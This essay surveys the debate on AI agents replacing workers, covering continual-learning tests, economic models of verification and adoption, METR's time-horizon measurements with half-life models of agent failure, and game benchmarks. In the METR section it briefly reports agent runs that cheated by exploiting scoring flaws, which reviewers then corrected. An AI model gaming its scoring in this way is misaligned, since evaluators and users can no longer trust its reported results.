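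Another way around the problem is to have each agent work only briefly. In a comment on the Redwood Research blog, a reader guessed that most tasks could be split into pieces of about eight hours. A coordinating agent could then hand out the pieces of a project of any length, and the time horizon for well-specified work would suddenly become almost unlimited. This works well when the pieces fit together predictably. In the client account, however, the coordinator would need to know which request to refuse before it could tell another agent to draft the refusal, so the private knowledge would still have to be kept somewhere. Human organisations face the same difficulty, and they cope partly because employees can ignore the official division of labour when it stops making sense.

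### What agents learn from experience in 2026

Researchers have started to measure whether agents improve with experience. *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) lists several new tests, ranging from forecasting world events to repairing a series of faults in one software project. It adds a test in which the agent carries what it has learned from one machine-learning research task to the next.

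*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) is the test closest to office work. More than 50 professionals wrote its 120 tasks, which cover 89 roles, from finance to healthcare. Each task is a sequence of five assignments in the same role, and agents must pass each assignment to unlock the next. Later assignments draw on tools, files, preferences or lessons from earlier ones. Agents keep their notes and other saved material from task to task, but their weights stay fixed. In one version, agents submit their work once, while in the other, agents that fail receive a diagnosis and may try again.

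The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and finished all five assignments in 23.3% of the tasks. The second attempt with feedback raised the assignment pass rate by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems.

The ladder makes the headline figure look worse than the agent's work on any one assignment, because an agent that fails the first assignment also loses the other four. Suppose an agent had a 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached. It would finish all five about 24% of the time (0.75⁵) and pass about 46% of all assignments. Those figures are very close to the real ones, so the best system performed much like an agent with a steady 75% success rate, which neither improved with experience nor got worse. Later assignments may be harder, in which case the steady rate could hide some learning. The comparison between one attempt and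 two doesn't show whether the agent learned, since a second attempt would help even an agent that remembered nothing.

Memory can also do harm. *Holding a Steady Course* (2026) cites papers titled "Useful memories become faulty when continuously updated by LLMs" and "Agent skills can be harmful". For instance, an account manager's agent might turn one client's odd preference into a rule for every client.

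Changing the weights would answer Patel and Byrnes more directly. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues that this may be closer than most people assume. In February 2026 the company Sakana presented a system that reads a document and immediately generates a small adjustment to a model's weights, without the usual slow training, though Byrnes did not count this as real continual learning. Cursor, which makes programming software, has updated its own model from customers' sessions as often as every five hours. But most sessions give no clear sign of what the model should have done, and careless updates can damage abilities it already has.

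Experts have disagreed widely about how long a solution will take. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the problem might be easier than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The October exam results suggest that saved notes alone were not yet such a solution. One of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, told Patel that superhuman programming agents would speed up research so much that flexible learning would follow within the same year. That prediction depends on the first view being right about AI research.

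Patel's argument implies a long delay followed by large effects. Copies of one model could pool what each had learned, so a system that learned on the job might in effect learn every job at once. In June 2025 he expected this to cause a sudden jump in the value of AI. By December, writing again for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he expected companies to release early, partial versions first and to need another five to ten years to reach human level.

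## Third view: the obstacle lies in jobs and firms more than in the agent

People who hold the third view think that most workers would keep their jobs for a long time even if agents could stay on course for months and learn a job while doing it. To replace a worker, an employer has to give the agent that worker's information and authority, find someone to check the results and answer for them, and rearrange other people's work around the change, but better decisions by the agent help with only part of this.

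### Why email is still not automated

In spring 2025, METR's tests gave the best models a 50% time horizon of about an hour. Most emails take much less than an hour, and models could already write fluent ones, yet people went on writing their own. In *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025), the research group Epoch AI used this puzzle to ask why so many short tasks remained in human hands. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do whatever a person can.)

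The essay's author looked at emails from the previous year and asked what a model would have needed in order to answer them. For an email about a possible job, it would have needed to know whether the author wanted the job and when the author was free to talk. For a follow-up about a project, it would have needed to know what two people had said in an earlier conversation. A request for feedback required expertise that models lacked. Advice about Epoch's kind of research had to come from someone who knew what the work was like and how the organisation ran.

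Some of these obstacles are much easier to remove than others. Anyone can give an agent access to a calendar, but a firm would have to record colleagues' lunch conversations to make them available to it. Recording raises security and privacy problems, and people would have to accept it. The agent could ask what colleagues said, but explaining it might take as long as writing the email. The other gaps have more to do with the agent. Expertise depends on the agent's ability, and a system that learned on the job could work out someone's preferences from old replies. The email examples therefore support the second view as well as the third.

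Epoch AI also doubted that the one-hour figure applied to email, because METR had measured it mostly on software tasks. The researcher Tamay Besiroglu had pointed out that a similar analysis based on chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days. The same analysis gives modern chess programs a horizon of decades. The conversion from chess ratings to hours is speculative, and nobody has measured how well people play with that much time. Still, the chess programs could not have done ten minutes of office work. Systems can also do worse on other tasks than the one-hour figure suggests. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer chores that took people a median of 112 seconds, the best systems of spring 2025 succeeded a little over 40% of the time, while people managed about 73%.

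Employers also need more than a 50% success rate. The one-hour horizon shrank to about 15 minutes at 80% reliability. A rough extrapolation puts it below one minute at 99%, although METR warned that its data could not support estimates at such extremes.

Horizons have grown much longer since then, so these two explanations are now weaker. The essay's remaining explanation, that real tasks come in bundles, depends less on the model. If people could freely split work into pieces, a system that could do any one-second task could run the whole economy. In practice, the pieces depend on one another, as in the garden-centre account.

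### When checking costs more than doing

Once an agent can do a task for almost nothing, the main remaining cost is checking the work. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) built a theory on this idea in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, comparing two costs for every task. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify depends on a qualified checker's wage and experience, and on how long it takes for the outcome to become known.

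A compiler, the program that turns code into something a computer can run, reports some errors within milliseconds, while a bad venture capital investment may take years to fail. Catalini and colleagues count that wait as part of the cost of checking, even if the investor spends only a few hours reading the proposal, because someone is responsible for an undetected mistake the entire time. The two costs divide work into four groups.

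| | Checking is affordable | Checking is too expensive |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents do it cheaply** | Agents do the work and people check it. | Firms are tempted to use agents without checks. |
| **Agents do it badly or at high cost** | People do the work. | People do the work, and others have to trust their judgment. |

The theory also predicts when an agent replaces a worker and when it augments one. It divides labour into measurable work, which a metric can capture, and unmeasured work, such as setting goals and noticing problems that no metric picks up. Within measurable work, human hours and checked agent work simply add up, so one can replace the other. Total effective labour then combines the two kinds by multiplication:

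L = (unmeasured work)^(1−α) × (measurable work)^α

Here α, a number between zero and one, is the weight of measurable work. If α is one half and agents increase the amount of measurable work a hundredfold, effective labour rises tenfold. An extra hour of unmeasured work then adds ten times as much as before, while an extra hour of measurable work adds a tenth as much. In a consulting firm, the same agent could replace the analyst who builds the spreadsheets while making the partner who approves the report more valuable.

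The formula assumes that people are indispensable, so it cannot prove that they are. In this model, only people supply unmeasured work, and without any of it the total is zero. Catalini and colleagues expect the share of work that relies on human judgment to shrink. When a check becomes automatic, as with a software test, they reclassify it as measurable work. Experts who correct agents also produce records that developers can use to train better agents.

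A shortage of checkers does not guarantee anyone a job, because in the top right of the table a firm may save money by using agents unchecked while its customers or the public bear the losses. Catalini and colleagues regard this as the main danger and want liability rules that make the firm pay. They also worry about where future checkers will come from, because people learn to spot a bad contract or a weak analysis by spending years on routine ones, and agents take over that routine work first.

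Catalini and colleagues warn that if a second AI system checks the first, the two may share blind spots, so that checking appears to get easier while the same errors go undetected. They include this in their model as a large penalty but do not measure it, so how much checking people must do remains an empirical question.

In a conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out that a 70% score can describe two different kinds of agent. If an agent always succeeds at the same 70% of tasks, a firm could hand those tasks over and stop checking, but if it may fail at any task three times in ten, someone has to check everything. Narayanan's group tested models released over about two years and found that accuracy rose greatly, while reliability, which includes this kind of consistency, rose by only five or ten percentage points.

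### Why firms may change slowly

Narayanan and his colleague Sayash Kapoor make a broader case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed the economy over decades. They distinguish four stages, each with its own speed limit: the invention of new AI methods, the development of useful products, the decision to use them, and the resulting changes in firms, habits and laws. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that their forecast does not depend on AI progress slowing down.

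Their main historical example is the factory. Early factories had one large steam engine that drove all the machines through belts and gears. When electricity arrived, owners replaced the engine with an electric power source and gained little. The large gains came about 40 years later, after owners had rearranged their factories around production lines, which they could do because electric power can go wherever it is needed. They also had to change how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan expects similarly disappointing results from the "drop-in" AI worker, which would take over an employee's job and leave the rest of the firm unchanged.

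Safety concerns also slow adoption. A tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who has not yet spotted the illness. Firms also leave much of their knowledge unwritten, so developers may have to study each industry, or even each organisation, separately to learn how the work is done.

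Software engineering is a hard test for this view, because agents are strongest there and few regulations restrict them. In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor divide the job into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering it, which includes testing, maintaining and answering for the result. Agents have greatly reduced the time spent writing code, but Narayanan estimates that this was only about a third of the work. Even if it took no time, an engineer could finish at most 50% more projects. This fits the finding that agents have increased the amount of code far more than the number of software releases.

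Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at companies that had blamed layoffs on AI. Block, a payments company, cut 4,000 jobs in February 2026, and Snap cut about 1,000 in April. Both were under financial pressure. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, but only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. New York asks employers to tick a box on mass-layoff notices if AI played a part. By late May only Nespresso had ticked it, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers covered by such notices.

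This is good evidence that mass replacement had not happened by mid-2026, but layoffs are a poor measure of slower substitution. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say firms mostly adjust by hiring fewer people. They cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that US employment of software engineers is still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would without AI.

Their prediction that the outer layers will stay human is less secure. They argue that once an agent can make a decision, every competitor can delegate it too, so people move on to harder decisions that still give a firm an advantage. They see no limit to this process because software keeps getting more complex. But it protects workers only if humans remain better than agents at the harder decisions, and supporters of the first view expect agents to catch up there too. The argument about delivery does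 not depend on ability in the same way, because a society can insist that a person answer for the result however good agents become.

### Work that customers or the law reserve for people

Doctors can be sued for malpractice and must follow professional codes, and regulators control medical devices. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, these constraints are one reason many doctors use AI to transcribe their notes but few let it make decisions about patients. Voters may also want human judges and legislators even if an AI system could reach better decisions.

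In other work, customers value having a human do it. A dying patient may want human company, and readers of a memoir want to know that someone lived through the events it describes. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes one camp in the jobs debate that expects AI to make society richer and so create many new jobs of this kind.

A legal requirement protects a role better than it protects the number of people in it. Suppose the law requires an engineer to sign every safety report. If agents did all the analysis, one engineer might sign as many reports as ten people used to produce. The number of engineers a firm needed would then depend on how long a responsible check took and how many more reports clients ordered at the lower price.

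Radiology shows how demand can offset the labor that AI saves. About a decade ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that radiologists would be practically extinct within five years. Their numbers have grown instead, even though they use AI enthusiastically. Narayanan thinks one reason is that faster and cheaper scans led to more scans. His other example, translation, is less convincing. In 2026 he said that translator employment had stayed roughly stable even though machines had come close to human quality nearly ten years earlier, but in 2025 he and Kapoor had listed translators among the few occupations with substantial job losses.

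### The reply: a capable agent would fit in like a new colleague

People who hold the first view answer that firms already know how to take on capable strangers. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel calls the slow-diffusion explanation "cope", an excuse for models that still lack important abilities. He quotes Steven Byrnes, who observes that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly, without waiting for it to reorganise. Patel adds that an agent with human-level abilities would be easier to take on than a person, partly because it could read all of a company's messages and files within minutes. Hiring people is also risky because employers can't easily tell good candidates from bad ones, but they could copy an agent that had proved itself. Patel thinks current models have had so little effect because they are far from having human-level abilities.

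This is a good answer to the electricity example. Factories needed a new layout because an electric motor had different strengths from a steam engine. The more an agent resembles a capable employee, the less a firm needs to redesign to use it. An agent that could join meetings and ask questions would also gather much of the missing context in the email examples by itself.

The reply works less well for accountability, but it still has some force. Managers don't check every email a remote employee sends because they can rely on the employee's record and can dismiss or sue the employee. An agent could build up a record too, and its supplier could promise to pay for its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell such insurance. However, insurers need to know how often an agent fails and how much its failures cost, which is hard to learn when mistakes take years to appear. Insurance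 also can't satisfy a law that requires a human to make the decision.

The two camps agree on more than the titles of their work suggest. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. But in Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), three people who wrote the *AI 2027* scenario agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI would behave like a normal technology until it could learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as the best people. They also agreed that the effects of such a system would not be normal at all if companies deployed it within the next decade.

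Narayanan and Kapoor see the remaining disagreement as largely about where such a system could come from. They think developers cannot build it in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from real organisations, which limit how fast it can learn. This makes the third view partly a claim about agents. It does not fit easily with their 2026 essay, in which they say that better capabilities alone will not remove the outer layers of an engineer's job.

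### What would tell the two views apart

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who expects faster change than Narayanan does, asked whether he would change his mind if a small team built an agent that could reliably shop or plan a wedding, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He said this would be "super convincing", because he did not expect high costs to last. It would also count against his view if training on games and simulations carried over to messy real tasks, or if AI companies let their own systems lead teams and move large sums of money. A commenter discussing *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would also revise his view considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked without special preparation in 2025 or 2026.

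Most of these tests concern what agents can do. Comparing different firms that use the same agents would help show whether firms are the obstacle. Narayanan and Kapoor mention investors who buy ordinary businesses, such as accounting firms and dental practices, and rebuild them around AI. If old routines protect jobs, a rebuilt accounting firm should soon need far fewer people per client than a traditional firm with the same software. If the agents are the obstacle, the rebuilt firm will still need people to make much the same decisions.

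The timing of job losses would also help distinguish the first view from the third. If the first view is right, firms will replace more workers soon after a much better agent comes out, including firms that have changed little else. If the third is right, job losses will rise more slowly, following changes in contracts, insurance and the organisation of work, and will keep rising even if models stop improving.

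## Do errors build up as tasks get longer?

People who hold the first view say agents fail at long tasks mainly because their mistakes accumulate, and that this weakness is shrinking fast. METR's time horizons are the best evidence that agents can handle longer tasks each year. They are weaker evidence about why, because several patterns of error would produce nearly the same horizons.

### How METR measures a time horizon

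METR starts with self-contained, checkable tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has to be one connected piece of work. Solving 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems counts as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since 1,000 people could finish them all in an hour. Debugging a complex system can count as a long task, because each repair reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

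METR then pays skilled professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. When METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the time someone took while testing the task.

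Next, METR runs each agent six times on every task. Software and staff look for runs in which the agent cheated by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and reviewers correct those scores. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the agent's chance of success, S, on a task that takes a person time t:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the 50% horizon, since the formula gives one half when t equals h. β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h divided by 4^(1/β), so an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of one has an 80% horizon of half an hour.

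The horizon describes how hard the work is, not how long the agent spends on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's success rate can also vary widely between tasks of similar length, so a 50% horizon does not mean it has an even chance on every task of that length. METR gave GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

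### From an hour to a working week

In METR's original results from March 2025, the best agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. METR estimated the seven-month doubling time from 170 tasks and models going back to 2019, and the 80% horizon had grown at almost exactly the same rate.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the suite to 228 tasks, including 31 that take a person eight hours or more, up from 14. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but for models released since 2023 it fell from 165 days to 131, with an interval from 107 to 161. Some of this apparent acceleration came from the choice of tasks. The new suite raised GPT-5's horizon by 55%, to 214 minutes, and cut the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57%, although neither model had changed. METR thought the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty.

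Agents soon reached the limits of this suite too. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about 5.3 hours, with an interval from about 2.8 to 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* estimates the horizon of its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. By May, METR was warning that the suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR published its next major update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. Its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information, says recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also gives a doubling time for the horizon of roughly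 3.6 months, which would mean tenfold growth in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the old seven-month rate. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, so "a working week" is a rough description of difficulty.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of work, measured by how long a human would take. This would explain why a two-week task is harder than a one-week task even if the second week is just more of the same.

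Call this risk λ per minute. Over a short stretch of length Δ, the agent avoids failure with probability 1 − λΔ. A task of length t contains t/Δ such stretches, and the agent has to get through all of them, so its chance of success is (1 − λΔ)^(t/Δ). As the stretches become shorter, this approaches e^(−λt). If h is the length at which the chance is one half, then h = ln 2/λ, and the formula becomes:

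S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord calls h, the 50% horizon, the agent's half-life because radioactive decay follows the same formula. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The chance depends only on the task's total length, not on how many steps it is divided into.

The same formula gives the horizon at any other success rate p, which is h × log₂(1/p). If the November result means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, the half-life model gives these lengths:

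| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours |
| 80% | about 13 hours |
| 90% | about 6 hours |
| 99% | about 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | about 3½ minutes |

An agent that succeeds at week-long tasks half the time would thus be 99% reliable only on tasks of about half an hour. The horizons for higher success rates grow at the same rate as the 50% horizon but reach each length later. With a seven-month doubling time, Ord put the delay for the 99% horizon at about four years. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would be just under two years.

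Ord found that the half-life formula fitted METR's results about as well as METR's own curve, even though it has one adjustable number instead of two. The formula predicts that the 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes, or about 0.25 times the 50% horizon, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data.

### Why GPT-5 fits the formula less well

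GPT-5, released in August 2025, fits a constant risk of failure less well. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives METR's original results for it as a 50% time horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a ratio of 5.5. A constant risk of failure implies a ratio of 3.1, which would put the 80% horizon at about 44 minutes.

Some of the difference may come from the measurement. METR's interval for the 50% horizon alone ran from 68 to 281 minutes. METR also points out that it does not estimate the 80% horizon separately. Both horizons come from one curve with two parameters, so getting better at very long tasks can flatten an agent's curve and lower its 80% horizon.

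GPT-5's 80% horizon also falls in a range where horizons are hard to estimate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the results for 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so a small change in an agent's success rate could greatly change an 80% horizon in this range. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* goes further and argues that METR's 80% horizons are wrong by a factor of about ten.

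If the difference is real, the risk of failure may fall as an agent gets further into a task. An agent that misunderstands its instructions may go wrong at once, while one that has understood them and found the right files may be fairly safe from then on. Statisticians often model changing risk with the Weibull curve, S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^κ), where s sets the time scale. The risk is constant when κ is one and falls over time when κ is below one. GPT-5's two horizons would imply a κ of about 0.67. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that an analysis by Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord himself concluded in 2026 that agents "probably don't have a constant hazard rate" and that their risk declines during a task.

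But tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and this can produce the same curve even if the risk never changes during any task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 35 minutes on half of all tasks and 20 hours on the other half. At 25 minutes, it completes 61% of the hard tasks and 99% of the easy ones, or 80% overall. At 137 minutes, it completes 7% and 92%, or about 50% overall. These results match GPT-5's 80% and 50% horizons. The average risk seems to fall because most attempts at hard tasks fail early, so the later successes come almost entirely from easy tasks.

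This example also resembles what METR found when it ran GPT-5 repeatedly on the same tasks. GPT-5 nearly always succeeded on some tasks and almost never on others, whereas a fixed 50% chance of success on every task would produce mixed results on nearly all of them. So differences between tasks must explain at least part of the shape of the curve, a possibility Ord raised in a 2025 footnote.

Zhao proved that if the 80% horizon is less than 25% of the 50% horizon, METR's horizon curve cannot show whether the risk of failure falls, stays constant or rises during each task, however accurately METR measures it. Each of the three patterns can produce the same curve, given the right mix of easy and hard tasks. GPT-5's 80% horizon is 18% of its 50% horizon, so the result applies to it.

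### What repeated runs add

Repeated runs contain more information. If the risk of failure is constant over time, an agent is as likely to succeed four times in a row at a one-hour task as once at an equally difficult four-hour task, whether the tasks are easy or hard. So if longer tasks have the same mix of difficulty as shorter ones, the length at which an agent has a 50% chance of four successes in a row should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon.

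Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which this length was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon. A four-hour task was therefore harder than four repetitions of a one-hour task. In Zhao's framework, this corresponds to a κ of about 1.6 for each task, so the risk rises, which is the opposite of what GPT-5's two horizons seemed to suggest.

Agents may fail more often on longer tasks because they become more likely to fail as they work, perhaps because they have more material to keep track of. Or long tasks may be harder from the start, because a problem that takes an expert two days is usually subtler than one that takes an hour. METR records whether the agent succeeded at the end, and each of its tasks has only one length, so these records cannot show which explanation is right.

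Zhao therefore built a task that can be made longer without changing its early steps. A language model receives a starting number and two lists. At each step, it multiplies its current number by the next entry in the first list and adds the next entry in the second. All results stay between zero and nine, so the arithmetic never gets harder. The short version has 24 steps, and the long version has the same 24 followed by 24 more. In the pilot experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, worked through 100 such problems eight times at each length.

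The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when another 24 steps followed. Two more experiments with new chains showed the same effect. So did an experiment with another model, gpt-oss-20b, whose success rate on the first 48 steps was 32 percentage points lower when the chain continued to 96 steps.

The extra errors were spread unevenly across the steps. In one of the later experiments with Qwen3-8B, the failure rate on steps 19 to 24 was 1.8% when the task ended there and 13.4% when it continued. The model did even worse in the second half of the long chains. In the pilot, the share of 48-step chains it completed was about 50 percentage points lower than it would have been if the risk of failure had stayed the same as in the first 24 steps.

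Zhao then gave Qwen3-8B the long lists but asked only for the first 24 results. Most of the loss remained, even though the longer lists added just 144 tokens to the prompt. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for about half the loss. Longer input thus seems to make a model worse at steps it can otherwise do, and asking for more steps may add to the loss.

These were small models doing artificial arithmetic, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about how GPT-6 Astra would perform in an office. The direction of the effect matters more. If it holds for office work, errors build up faster than a calculation from short tasks would suggest, and an agent's success rate on one-day tasks would overstate its chance of getting through the first day of a month-long project. Researchers could test this on realistic work by giving agents the same first-day assignments twice, once as a complete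 task and once as the start of a longer one.

### How much recovery from mistakes is worth

Ord took the good fit of his formula as indirect evidence that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but the shape of the curve cannot show this on its own. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps but immediately repairs nine in ten of those mistakes. Its risk of an unrepaired mistake is then 0.1% per step. This risk is still constant, so the agent still has a half-life, but it is ten times as long.

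More generally, if an agent errs with probability ε at each step and repairs a share r of its errors, it completes n steps with probability (1 − ε(1 − r))^n. With ε at 1%, repair has the following effect:

| Share of errors repaired | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 69 |
| 50% | 61% | 138 |
| 90% | 90% | 693 |
| 99% | 99% | 6,931 |

Halving the share of errors that an agent leaves unrepaired lets it handle tasks about twice as long. Even if each repair takes ten extra steps, in which the agent can make further mistakes, an agent that repairs 90% of its errors completes the 100-step plan about 90% of the time.

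Under the half-life model, the growth from a 59-minute horizon to a 40-hour one means the risk of failure in an hour of human work fell from about one half to 1.7%. Agents might have achieved this by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them, and METR's horizons do not show how much each contributed. The difference matters for other kinds of work, because skill at avoiding programming errors may not help an agent much in a negotiation, while a general habit of checking and correcting its own work might.

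An agent can recover only from errors it detects. If it misreads its instructions, it will probably check its work against the same misreading and find nothing wrong. If one error in ten is of this kind, repairing all the others would make the tasks it can complete at most ten times longer. To go further, the agent has to make fewer such errors or learn of them from an outside source, such as a test or a colleague.

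When outside checks are good, errors may hardly build up. The half-life model assumes that failure at any point ruins the whole task. But in the very large software projects that Redwood Research described, a test on day 30 can reveal a mistake made on day 1, in time for the agent to fix it. A longer project contains more mistakes but also allows more time to find them, so success depends mainly on whether the tests catch the important ones.

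People may already benefit from this kind of recovery. In METR's original data, they succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. With a constant risk of failure, their success rate should have fallen to about 6% at 12 hours, but it was still above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier failures. He also noted that the human curve combines people of different ability, which would flatten it just as mixing easy and hard tasks flattens an agent's curve.

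### How far to trust the horizons

The most obvious weakness of METR's measurements is that they include few very long tasks. *How to game the METR plot* says that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results between two and four hours were based on only six tasks, most of them from cybersecurity contests. An AI company could therefore have raised its model's horizon by training it on such contests. METR (2026) acknowledges that the results become more sensitive to choices in the analysis as agents get close to solving the whole suite. Correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and affected those of earlier AI models less.

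METR has responded mainly by adding tasks, which has helped. The upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the central estimate with the original suite and 2.3 times with the January suite. The November suite includes tasks that would take people far longer. But METR had timed people on only five of the 31 long tasks in its January suite, and timing people gets more expensive as tasks lengthen to weeks.

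*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) examines how errors in the human times would affect agents' estimated horizons. It notes that METR treats each human time as exact, even when it comes from one or two attempts or from a guess, and that METR ignores failed attempts. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the intervals around the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because failed attempts suggest that a task takes longer than the successful ones imply.

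A systematic error in the human times could matter more. If the speed of METR's typical tester differed from the average professional's by as much as individual testers' speeds differ from one another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and a horizon of 40 hours could become anything from about 17 hours to 92. Yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every agent's horizon is too, and the rate of growth stays the same. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 2.3 amounts to only about four months of progress.

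The growth rate would change if the error grew with task length. Suppose that experts' guesses for week-long tasks are double the true times, while the times for one-hour tasks are right. Measured growth from one hour to 40 would then be true growth from one hour to 20, and the doubling time over that range would be about 23% longer. True growth could also be faster than measured growth, because METR may have tested harder tasks on stronger people, who would finish them sooner than a typical professional. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and asked METR for the data.

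So the fast growth is much better established than the exact length of any one horizon, but it is unclear how long the growth will last. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four plausible trends to the January data. All four described the past about equally well but gave very different forecasts, so predicted dates depend heavily on which trend is used.

Another objection is that nearly all the tasks involve software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from other tests, including self-driving and the use of computers through their screens. The results for any single test were noisy, but together they pointed to a similar trend. A critic in a discussion at Transformer answered that these tests have many of the same faults as the original tasks: many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic,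 and AI companies train heavily for them. If so, the tests could all be wrong for the same reasons, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for the trend.

Even if horizons grow at a similar rate for every kind of work, their lengths can differ enormously. METR expects horizons for economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. If some kind of work had a horizon a thousand times shorter than 40 hours, agents would succeed about half the time only on tasks of two or three minutes. Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons measured on work inside AI companies are already far shorter than extrapolations from METR's chart. Faisal reports that agents still did worse than people on the judgment tasks that METR added in November.

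## Do agents choose well when feedback is slow or missing?

An agent that can work steadily for a week may still spend it on the wrong thing. METR measures time horizons mostly on tasks with checkable results, so they are little evidence of how well agents choose when nobody can quickly tell whether a choice was good. Games and simulated businesses are the most direct tests of interactive decision-making, because every action changes the situation and a program reports what happened within seconds. Research is a harder test, since a result can cost thousands of dollars to obtain and sometimes the only feedback is an expert's opinion.

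### Games

*BALROG* (Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six games, ranging from simple errands in a grid world to NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. The leading models of 2024 made about a third of the possible progress on average, and less than 2% in NetHack. They often ended the game soon after starting by walking out of the dungeon, even though they answered correctly when asked separately what leaving would do. Two years later, the agents in the wholesale simulation similarly worked out why customers were ordering less but seldom acted on it.

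Models have since become much better at games. Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, introduced SpireClimb, Epoch AI's test based on a strategy game from the late 2010s. The player climbs a tower, fights monsters with a deck of cards and usually adds a card after each fight. The agent has to read the screen, click on the right things and play for long stretches without help. In six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning more than 90% of runs at the base difficulty. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give these results:

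| Game and difficulty | Best models | Top human players (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, base | GPT-6 Astra 98% | not given |
| Original, hardest | GPT-6.1 Sol 20%, GPT-6 Astra 17% | 85% |
| Sequel, hardest | GPT-6 Astra 35% | 95% |

The other models in the test won almost no runs at the original's hardest difficulty.

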